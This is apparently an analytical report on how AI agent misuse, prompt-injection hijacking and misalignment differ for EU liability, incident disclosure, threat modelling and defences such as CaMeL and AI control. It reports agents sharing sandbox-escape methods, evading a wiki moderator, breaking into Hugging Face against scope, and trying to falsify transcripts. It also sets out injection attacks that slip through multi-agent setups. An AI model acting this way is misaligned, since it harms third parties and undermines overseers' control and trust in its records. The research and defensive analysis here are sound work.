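The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. Victims have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. Courts judging whether a product was defective have to consider the cybersecurity requirements that bear on its safety. If a third party's act contributed to the damage, that doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The directive's preamble gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.

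Suppose a planted email makes a family's home assistant delete their photographs. If the assistant was defective because it was too easy to hijack, its maker would owe the family compensation and couldn't deduct anything for the hacker's part in it. This is similar to the argument for shifting the cost when the attacker has disappeared, but the maker would be liable even if the police caught the hacker.

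The directive would do little to help the shop, however. Only individuals can claim, and it covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not property or data used for business. It also excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy alone. The owner therefore couldn't use it to claim for the leaked tax returns, and the customers couldn't use it to recover the fake delivery fees they paid. Somebody who substantially modifies a product can legally become its manufacturer, so an owner who sold a retrained model might be liable for it in place of the company that built the original.

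The directive also depends on a company having put a product on the market or into service, so it is a poor fit for accidents during testing. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members of the European Parliament see a gap in the law, because neither individuals nor businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the AI Act is enough. The EU's AI Office has been able to fine companies under that act since 2 August 2026, but the fines don't compensate victims.

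### Who finds out

OpenAI handled two incidents in 2026 very differently because it put them in different categories. One was the Hugging Face intrusion, and the other was its agents' takeover of a German wiki.

From 24 May 2026, OpenAI's agents shared answers during timed web research tasks by posting them on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers later found about 17,000 posts there, under more than 3,700 names. The agents also exchanged ways to escape their sandboxes and tried to predict the next questions. When a moderator began deleting the posts in June, the agents set up backup pages. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would, and the editing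 stopped the next day.

OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki until 5 September, one day after researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their findings. It explained that "historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be reported in publications such as the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI saw the wiki as more of the misalignment it had already described in its research. By contrast, the Hugging Face breach affected the security of two companies, so OpenAI followed the usual process for security incidents and disclosed its role a day after making the connection.

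The explanation is consistent with how OpenAI classifies risks, but it may not be complete. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Representative Pat Ryan also said that after the Hugging Face breach, he and a colleague asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer.

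Whatever the reason, the label was a poor guide to who needed to know. The wiki's moderator was cleaning up after OpenAI's agents whether the company called their behaviour research or a security incident. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face less than three weeks after the wiki posts stopped. A public report in June might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI's own staff had already seen warnings and carried on. But other companies would have learned that agents under test could coordinate on public websites.

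#### Reporting duties

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told her that the transparency laws passed in the US so far wouldn't cover such events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI.

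The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadlines are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists what the reports must contain, including the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis.

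The code's deadlines depend mainly on the harm, so a company can't avoid them by calling an incident misalignment. But deciding whether an incident counts as serious still takes judgement. The Hugging Face intrusion was plainly a cybersecurity breach. Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki are harder to classify, since nobody was hurt and anyone could edit the site. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report, but didn't say when the report had arrived. If the incident counted as serious and OpenAI knew about it by 21 June, even the longest deadline would have expired on 6 July.

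Reporting an incident is easier for a company if the report doesn't amount to a confession. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A company's written account of what caused an accident can help anyone who wants to sue the company.

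American officials have since demanded more openness. On 9 October, after a breach at Anthropic, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but it did not specify penalties. It has also given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The SAFE AI Act would make incident reporting a legal duty with civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

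On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, whatever the company called it (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked which websites the agents had used, how the company had missed nearly 20,000 messages, and when it had told the board's safety committee. He wanted to know whether the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had seen the logs for the whole operation or only part of it. He gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer.

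### Telling the cases apart

If the email assistant's logs contain a request to send the tax folder to an outside address, that entry would look the same whether the owner typed the order, a stranger's email contained it, or the model came up with it on its own. To find where the instruction came from, an investigator has to search everything the model read before it made the request: the owner's messages, the mail, the files and any notes saved in memory from earlier sessions.

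An owner could fake a hijacking. For example, an owner who wanted to leak a business partner's files could email the assistant instructions from a throwaway account and then blame a hacker. The assistant's logs would look like those of a genuine hijacking, so the investigator would need other evidence, such as the mail provider's records or signs of who benefited.

A model's written reasoning can help explain why it acted. In Michelle's case, it showed that the assistant believed she had given permission. At Hugging Face, some agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and continued, which is much stronger evidence of misalignment. But written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how much the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model reveals about potential misbehaviour, and Blumenthal asked how the technical changes behind this would affect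 record-keeping. The Hugging Face agents had also tried to falsify transcripts of their work.

Investigators could also rerun the session with and without the suspicious email, repeating each many times because the model's responses vary. If the assistant sends the folder only when the email is there, the email was a cause, though that doesn't establish who wrote it. The test requires the same version of the model, and companies often replace their models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require companies to preserve model weights and activity data and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu.

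OpenAI runs an automated monitor that reviews agents' reasoning and actions. It can stop a conversation if an agent seems to be misreading its user's instructions in a consequential task, such as moving sensitive data. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a flag means somebody should review what the agent did, but doesn't establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent went against its instructions. The monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

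This caution is justified because the monitor has access to the conversation but not to the circumstances. It can detect that the assistant is about to send a tax folder to an unfamiliar address, but not whether the address belongs to the owner's new accountant or the owner is trying to cheat somebody. OpenAI therefore wants the person responsible for the task to compare the agent's actions with the intended work. It advises developers to keep request numbers, tool calls and their own application records, since its alerts aren't a complete history. An alert may give only a general category of concern, or no reason at all. The error code developers receive is worded less cautiously and includes the terms "misalignment" and "violation".

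The companies that might be liable hold most of this evidence. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation had made real independence impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that outside groups depend on the AI companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. Public authorities can demand more evidence than these groups can, and over a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the breach.

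A civil court may not need to know exactly why an AI agent caused harm. Lior points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from the circumstances without examining the software. Similarly, a court might hold the software firm liable because its assistant sent a client's tax returns to a stranger, without deciding whether the model was manipulated or failed to follow its instructions. To convict the owner, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the owner meant it to happen.

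## What the classification changes in threat models and research

The software firm's engineers need to know why the assistant sent out the tax returns if they want to prevent the next theft, even though a court may not. They need a threat model, which is a statement of who might cause harm, what that person can reach and which parts of the system the engineers can rely on. Misuse, hijacking and misalignment each lead to a different threat model for the same email assistant, and a defence that works well under one can be useless under another.

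### Three threat models for one assistant

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, wrote a threat model for an email and calendar assistant much like the shop's. They trust the user, who has the same access as the assistant and so has nothing to gain by tricking it. Their attacker is an outsider who can send emails and calendar invitations and may want to steal information, send mail in the user's name or hide messages from the user.

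That works for hijacking but leaves out the owner's fraud. The assistant gives the owner no new access, since the owner could have written to the customers by hand. It saves the owner labour, because it can write hundreds of convincing delivery notices in an evening. An engineer who followed this threat model would have no reason to check what the owner asks for.

Other researchers count harmful users as a threat but leave out the agent itself. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), on coding agents that control robots, covers users who don't realise their request is dangerous, users who want the harm, and outsiders who plant text. It has no category for an agent that turns a harmless request into a harmful act on its own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes such an agent as an insider threat and says taxonomies built around types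 of attack generally miss it. The survey also argues that no test before release can detect this threat, because by definition the agent behaves well in tests. That is true only of agents that fit the definition. Some misalignment does show up in tests, as when OpenAI's agents cheated and broke into Hugging Face during one.

For the shop's assistant, the three threat models look like this:

| | Harmful user | Outsider who plants text | Agent that goes wrong unprompted |
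|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The owner | A stranger | Nobody outside; the engineers treat the model as the risk |
| What the adversary controls | Requests, settings and approvals, plus the weights if the model is open | The content of emails and invitations | Every tool and file the assistant can use, including its memory |
| What the defence may trust | The model's training and the firm's software, if the owner can't alter them | The owner, the owner's request and the owner's approvals | The owner, and software outside the model |
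| What drives the frequency of harm | How many users want to do harm, and how easily they get past refusals | How many strangers can reach the assistant, what they can gain and how cheaply they can retry | How often people use the assistant, and how often its work triggers a bad habit |

An approval prompt protects the shop from a stranger because an honest owner reads it, but a dishonest owner will approve every fraudulent email. If the assistant itself is the problem, approval helps only when the prompt accurately describes the action, so the firm's software, rather than the model, should write the prompt.

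The last row affects how engineers should interpret a test. If the assistant makes an unprompted payment in one run out of 100,000, and the firm's customers run it a million times a month, the firm can expect about ten such payments a month. The same rate is much less reassuring for planted text, because attackers look for the emails that work, as CAISI's testers did, and send more of them. An average over ordinary tasks is a fair guide to misalignment if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. For hijacking, engineers need to know how the model responds to the worst email somebody could write. For misuse, they also need to know how many customers are dishonest, which testing the model can't measure.

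### Research on misuse

Researchers try to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities from harmful users. One method is refusal training, but a little further training can undo it, which suggests to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung that its effect is superficial. Researchers therefore want refusals that withstand both clever prompts and retraining.

A more thorough approach would remove the dangerous capability from the model. Shah and colleagues write that this has remained technically hard to achieve and may damage legitimate uses too much to be practical. It might suit knowledge about making pathogens, which few people need. It wouldn't suit the delivery scam, because the shop's assistant needs to write polite payment requests to send real invoices.

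How much harm a user can do also depends on their access to the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain that anyone who can send prompts can try a jailbreak, while retraining a model requires at least a service that offers it, and editing its internal activations requires the weights. Anyone who has the weights, whether published or stolen, has all of these options. Shah and colleagues therefore count protecting the weights as a defence against misuse. They want to limit how many employees can access the weights on their own, and to have developers work through interfaces the company can secure. They would also reserve dangerous capabilities for vetted users and monitor for suspicious requests.

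To test these layers, Shah and colleagues have testers try to misuse the model, and give them advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards because a real attacker may put in more effort. A company can then argue either that the model is incapable of the harm or that the safeguards have withstood serious attempts. Neither argument covers the stranger's email, because the testers act as dishonest users.

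### Research on hijacking

Refusal training does little to prevent the theft of the tax returns, because forwarding a tax return is an ordinary request, so the assistant has to work out who the request came from.

Copty and colleagues describe three methods of training models to resist injected instructions. Instruction Hierarchy trains a model to put instructions from higher-ranked parties first. StruQ sends instructions and data through separate channels and trains the model to obey only the instruction channel. SecAlign trains a model to prefer the authorised task to an injected one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such training offers some protection but no guarantee. The SecAlign model that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested sent more unauthorised replies than the original model.

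#### Designs that assume the model can be fooled

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead want systems that stay safe when an attack on the model succeeds. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that come close to this:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Almost nothing through planted text |
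| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Tamper with the text that the reading model returns |
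| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has turned it into a request | Influence that one request |

The designs that limit an attacker most are also the least useful to the user. An action selector couldn't summarise the shop's mail, because it never reads any. More flexible designs let an attacker tamper with a legitimate reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked model could hide stolen information in invisible characters, so even an owner who read every draft might miss it.

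CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines the dual LLM design with code-then-execute. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how this works. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the unread mail. A planning model that sees only this request writes a short program to fetch the mail, have it summarised and show the result. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program, and a second model with no tools reads the mail and writes the summary. The stranger's email may manipulate this second model, but the program contains no step that opens the tax folder or sends anything, so the worst result is a misleading summary.

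Paying the printer's bill is harder, since the account number has to come from an email. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these tags against a policy before each tool call. CaMeL can enforce a policy that blocks payments to account numbers from unknown senders, but only if the software firm thinks to write one.

#### What the protection costs

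CaMeL's protection has held up well in tests, but two later tests found a much larger loss of usefulness than the original results showed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarised those results as showing that CaMeL removed nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, with comparable task performance. In the later tests, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, applied CaMeL to teams of agents running on models of varying strength, and Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, applied it to single agents on open models, 13 of which were small enough for local use.

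| Test | Models | Successful attacks, without and with CaMeL | Loss in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 5, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 12.9% and 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points |
| Xu and colleagues | 15 open models | 16.7% and 0.1% | 34.5 percentage points |

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks on an extended version of AgentDojo and the loss in performance on a separate set of professional tasks. The loss was 13.4 points for their two strongest models. Better models may therefore lose less performance with CaMeL, because they are better at planning a whole task before seeing any data. Small models often couldn't write a working program, and with one of Xu and colleagues' models, the program failed to run in 68% of cases.

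CaMeL also takes more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that GPT-4o used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output on the median task with CaMeL as without it. Xu and colleagues' small models processed more than three times as much text with it.

Without any defence, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test. They caution that this may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks, since larger contests with adaptive attackers have broken every leading model. Xu and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to hijack than smaller ones within two families of open models. The caution about fixed attacks applies less to CaMeL's results, because even a better-worded email that might fool a trained model can't add a step to a program that the planning model wrote before the email was opened.

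That protection has a gap when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which CaMeL protected every agent. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had it summarised, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. Somebody had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the details to that address. All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL on their benchmark worked this way. When the researchers made the agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points.

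Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, a less compute-intensive design for small models. Before it reads any mail, the model commits to every action that changes something. Ordinary code then blocks an action unless the owner's request states its recipient, account or other target. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used less text than an undefended agent, but the agents completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence. If the owner asks the assistant to pay the printer's bill and the account number appears only in an email, the assistant has to ask the owner to confirm the number. The owner could then spot a false invoice, though a busy owner might confirm it anyway.

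These designs also struggle when the owner wants the assistant to follow somebody else's instructions, as in "do whatever my accountant asks in her last email". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant should very rarely need to choose its actions based on untrusted text, so fixing a plan in advance sacrifices little usefulness. But *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 41 defences couldn't handle tasks that depend on instructions in content the user has authorised, and describes such tasks as widespread. How much usefulness the shop would lose therefore depends on how often the owner delegates authority this way.

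### Research on misalignment

None of the designs that separate trusted from untrusted text would reliably stop an assistant that invents an invoice and pays it. CaMeL, for example, treats the planning model as trusted. If training has pushed that model too strongly towards completing the accounts, it can include the false payment in its program, and the interpreter will make the payment unless a policy forbids it.

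Shah and colleagues would start with the model's training. People have to be able to tell good work from bad, because a trainer who can't distinguish a real invoice from an invented one will reward both. Amplified oversight aims to improve this judgement, partly by using AI, so that people can supervise systems that outperform them. Researchers also have to find the situations in which a model needs feedback from people so that it behaves well in new ones.

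In case training fails, Shah and colleagues would treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions, which researchers call AI control. They are wary of using the monitor's findings to train the model, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. In the shop's case, the payment software could require every invoice to come from an outside sender. That check would stop the invented invoice even if nobody knew why the assistant had invented it.

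### Which defence stops which threat

The table applies these defences to the shop's assistant. The entries are judgements based on how each defence works, not measurements.

| Defence | Dishonest owner | Stranger's email | Assistant that goes wrong by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training that resists removal | Yes, until the owner gets around it | Only if the assistant would refuse the request from anyone | Little |
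| Vetting users and securing weights | Yes, for dangerous capabilities | No | Only if the assistant tries to copy itself |
| Training on the order of instructions | Only if a higher-ranked rule forbids the request | Often | Little |
| Separating untrusted text from decisions (CaMeL) | No | Nearly always | No, without a suitable policy |
| Matching targets to the owner's request (CapLite) | No | Yes for actions, no for the wording of messages | Partly |
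| Alignment training and oversight | Partly, through refusals | Partly | Yes, but not reliably |
| The owner's approval | No | Yes, if the owner reads carefully | Yes, if the owner reads carefully |
| Least privilege | Partly | Largely | Largely |

Xu and colleagues designed CapLite to defend against planted text, but it also helps with unprompted misbehaviour because its code blocks any payment to an account the owner didn't name, including one the model made up.

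Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. If the assistant can't send mail while it is summarising the inbox, it can't forward the tax returns to a stranger or start haggling with suppliers. The engineers don't need to predict which of these it would otherwise have done.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) develop this idea into a proof in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*. Their example is an agent that a security firm hires out to look for weaknesses in a client's websites. The operator writes a contract specifying which sites the agent may contact, what types of request it may send and how many, and who may receive the findings. A monitor checks every action against the contract before it happens. It blocks the agent from following a redirect to an unlisted site, or from sending its findings to an attacker when a malicious page tells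 it to.

David and colleagues prove that every action the monitor allows satisfies the contract, even if the agent is hijacked, has a hidden backdoor or deliberately tries to break the rules. They used a proof checker to verify the central theorems. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor. It doesn't cover mistakes in the contract or information hidden inside permitted messages.

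Least privilege offers limited protection against a dishonest owner. Someone other than the owner has to set the limits, so the software firm would need to lock them. Even then, the scam needs no unusual access, because it consists of emails from the shop's own account to its customers. The harm is in the wording, and David and colleagues' guarantee excludes harm of this kind. The firm could reduce the fraud by capping the number of messages per day, but stopping it takes a model that refuses to write the emails or someone who notices the pattern.

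### When better obedience helps the wrong person

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because a misuser needs a system that reliably does what they want. Training on human feedback, for example, makes models more helpful and better at following instructions. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations, gives people finer control. Both methods can also serve harmful purposes. Constitutional AI, in which a model's training feedback comes from another model, makes it easier to train "pernicious systems", as its developers acknowledged. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that their conclusion about catastrophic misuse is speculative.

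They also distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match a person's at one time, from dynamic alignment, in which the system keeps up as the person's goals change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a criminal. If customers stop believing the delivery notices, the owner can switch to fake tax demands and the assistant will follow. But it would also help an owner who lost his nerve, because the assistant would stop when he told it to.

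The trade-off isn't inevitable. Training a model to be harmless counteracts it, and so does aligning the model with the interests of everyone it affects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also expect many policies, such as outside risk assessments and slower competition between companies, to reduce both risks.

They make an exception for robustness, which means keeping a system's behaviour stable when someone feeds it unusual or hostile input. Robustness research doesn't try to give a model new goals, so they see no equally direct path from it to misuse. Defences against hijacking are a form of robustness, so the exception should cover them, and in the shop's case it mostly does. CaMeL makes the assistant harder for strangers to control and doesn't change the owner's control. A fraudulent owner gains nothing directly from it, and it makes the assistant less useful to him too.

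The exception is less certain for training meant to make a model obey higher-ranked parties more firmly. If the AI company and the software firm are honest, this training helps them override the owner. But a criminal who runs an open model on a private computer can write the operator's instructions himself, and the training then makes the agent obey him more firmly.

Research on hijacking defences also indirectly benefits criminals. An agent set loose to commit fraud reads replies from its victims and pages from the websites it attacks. Defenders could plant instructions to stop there, and rival criminals could plant instructions to take the agent over. An agent that resists planted instructions would ignore both. This harm seems small next to the benefit for the many honest users whose agents read strangers' mail every day. Criminals also have to get past the model's refusals, which hijacking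 defences don't weaken.

Robustness could also make misalignment more dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that nobody can redirect a perfectly robust system, which is dangerous if its goals were badly chosen. An assistant that ignored all outside text would also ignore a bank's warning that it was paying a fraudster.

### Whether the labels matter

One defence can help against several threats, so the labels may seem unnecessary. David and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on why the agent misbehaves. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single check against both dishonest users and planted text. A supervisor that can't see the emails or web pages the agent has read checks whether each tool request suits the assistant's role, serves the user's request, and matches details the user specified, such as the recipient. If not, the agent gets one chance to correct itself.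 Attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, and usefulness fell by an average of 1.45%. However, the attacks were all hand-written, and the dishonest users in the tests only tried to swap one ordinary language task for another, which is very different from attempting fraud.

OpenAI's defences overlap as well. In the system card for a later version of Operator, its browser agent, OpenAI reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 94% of the test cases that called for it, and in all the financial transactions. The company also counts these confirmations among its basic defences against prompt injection. For the original Operator, it used the same word for every source of harm. Dentosal, a LessWrong user, quoted a passage saying that the user, the model or the website "might be misaligned", and found the wording odd.

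An engineer could reasonably decide to build good layers of defense and let other people argue about terms. For the shop's assistant, this is mostly right, because narrow permissions and careful approval prompts would prevent more harm than any agreement about terms.

But people also use the labels to decide what to test, since a tester has to choose an attacker and the label usually determines which one. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists harmful tasks, model mistakes and prompt injections as separate areas of risk. Shah and colleagues plan separate research on misuse and misalignment, with a separate safety argument for each, and set mistakes aside. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* trains models against harmful users and malicious tools with a single method, but scores them on one benchmark for dangerous user requests and another for malicious tool output.

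Cases that fall between the labels can then go untested. Suppose the owner copies a paragraph from a website into a request without noticing that it contains an instruction to pay a certain account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention this kind of accident. The owner is honest, so tests with dishonest users don't cover it. The instruction is in the owner's request, so defences that trust the request don't protect against it. CapLite would probably let the payment through, because it treats an account number in the request as the owner's choice.

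The attack through the notification agent is another example. CaMeL's protection held in tests on single agents, and the failure appeared only when Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several. Something similar happened with OpenAI's agents when one mistook another's "GO" for authorisation. Testing one agent alone or with a hostile stranger would not have reproduced this.

Many pairings of an attack with a safeguard meant to stop it remain untested. A survey of attacks on agents, which shares the title *Agents of Chaos* with the separate experiments on whether agents obey strangers, collected 660 such pairings. Researchers had directly assessed 278 of them, and only 32 of those showed strong coverage. The gaps include attacks that take effect after a delay and attacks that combine several steps. These figures don't prove that labels cause the gaps, since testing is expensive and the field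 is young. Nor does a gap in one team's plans mean that the whole company ignores the problem. One of Beurer-Kellner's co-authors works at Google, for example, although researchers at Google DeepMind gave hijacking no clear place in their four areas.

Better labels alone wouldn't close these gaps, because some cases will fall between the entries of any short list. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* takes a more practical approach, describing each threat by the part of the system where it appears, the trust boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the kinds of agent in which researchers have studied it. For the copied paragraph, a tester would record that a stranger's text crossed into the owner's request and ended in a payment, which is enough to design a test whichever label the case receives.
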